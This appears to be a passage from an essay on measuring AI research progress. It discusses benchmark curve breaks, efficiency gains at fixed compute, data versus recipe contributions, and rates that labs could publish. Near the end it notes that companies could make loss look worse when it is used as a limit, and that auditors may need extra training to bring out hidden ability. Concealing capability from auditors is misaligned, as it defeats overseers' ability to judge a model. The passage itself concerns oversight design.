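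This resembles the harder regime, but the models were still below human level on the tasks where they lagged, so training explains the gap better. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. In a harder regime above human level, progress would instead slow on tasks after models had passed the best people.

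Researchers could look for that pattern by comparing the pace of improvement before and after a model first beat the best expert, across many tasks where this happened at different times. If the pace on each task has an error of 25% and the errors are independent, averaging over 25 tasks cuts the error to 5%, which is about what the worked example requires. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, since the same models would be tested on every task, so researchers would need many more tasks or several companies' models. They would also have to know that research effort hadn't changed at the same time, and that the tests could still measure differences between superhuman models.

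Comparing companies can also help show what caused a bend in the curve. If research itself gets harder or easier at some level of capability, every company's curve should bend at about the same score, whatever the date. If a new method causes the bend, each company's curve should bend when that company adopts the method. The breaks that nostalgebraist pointed out in OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores, about a year apart, allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's break came when its models scored around 127. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored about 130 in mid-2024, and Anthropic's scores rose for more than a year before its own break, probably to somewhere near 150. So a new method, most likely reinforcement learning, probably caused these two breaks, rather than a particular level of capability.

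An index can also hide a real bend in the curve. dprkay suggests that ECI may tend to form straight lines because benchmark makers respond to progress in models, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. Researchers can partly avoid this by testing every new model on a fixed set of old tasks, as OpenAI did with its sample of code.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The simplest request is Raschka's, to change the horizontal axis of OpenAI's loss chart to the computation used for each training run. Models that still follow the old curve would have improved through scale, and models that fall below it through better methods or data. OpenAI has the figures, and the chart would largely settle how much of the break was catching up.

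The next step is to measure methods at a fixed amount of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 operations, and its best 2026 model with better methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient.

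Some methods help more in larger runs, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that extra help. Davidson therefore proposes training a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 amount of computation, then finding how much computation the old methods would need to match its performance. In the example they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the distortion is probably small in practice, because companies are likely to compare methods every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. It would be large only if a company found a method when runs were small and measured it after runs had grown a thousandfold. A 1.1-fold gain might then look fourfold.

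However, a small difference can matter when r is close to 1. On a log scale, a 2.5-fold gain is 24% smaller than a 3.3-fold gain. An r of 1.2 calculated from the larger figure would be 0.91 with the smaller one, which changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish their measurements at fixed computing power. If they repeated the measurement every few months, the series would also give the best early warning of a change in β, because growth in chips wouldn't affect the results.

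Laboratories could also find out which kind of progress had slowed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the gains from data and training recipes. They took a published recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold, so about two-thirds of the gain on a log scale came from data.

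Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the models had been trained on different data and comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair. The benchmarks made the results noisier, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Still, a laboratory could run the same experiment with its own recipes. If improvement got harder because human text and human feedback stopped being useful, the gains from data should shrink first while gains from better model designs continued. If both shrank together, that would point to a more general cause.

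In a separate experiment, a laboratory could isolate the effect of AI help by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and a year-old model to the others. Both groups would work on equally hard problems at the same time with the same number of chips, so any difference in progress would come from the AI. This would measure how much a better model raises research output, a part of φ, without relying on employees' opinions. Comparing the progress of the teams with the older model to that of similar teams a year earlier would then show whether research itself had become harder or easier.

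Comparable records from several companies would also help. Mowshowitz thinks the path of each company's loss over time is the most useful thing to publish first, even if the numbers can't be compared between companies. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily assemble one set of text for testing every leading developer's models.

Loss will become harder to trust if it is also used as a limit, because companies would have a reason to make it look worse. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model which never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its tokenizer or trained its models on something other than predicting the next piece of text. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and run extra training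 to bring out any hidden ability.

Outsiders would also need the quantities in the feedback-loop calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They would need the growth rate of software efficiency at fixed computing power, and the growth rates of the staff, AI labour and chips that went into research, to calculate r. They would need the number of ECI points that each doubling of efficiency adds, and the gain in research effort from each point, to calculate φ.

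All of these are rates or ratios, so a company could publish them without revealing its absolute numbers. For example, it could report that its research computing doubled in nine months without saying how many chips it owns. If companies published these figures every quarter, outsiders could recalculate r and φ separately and see which had changed.
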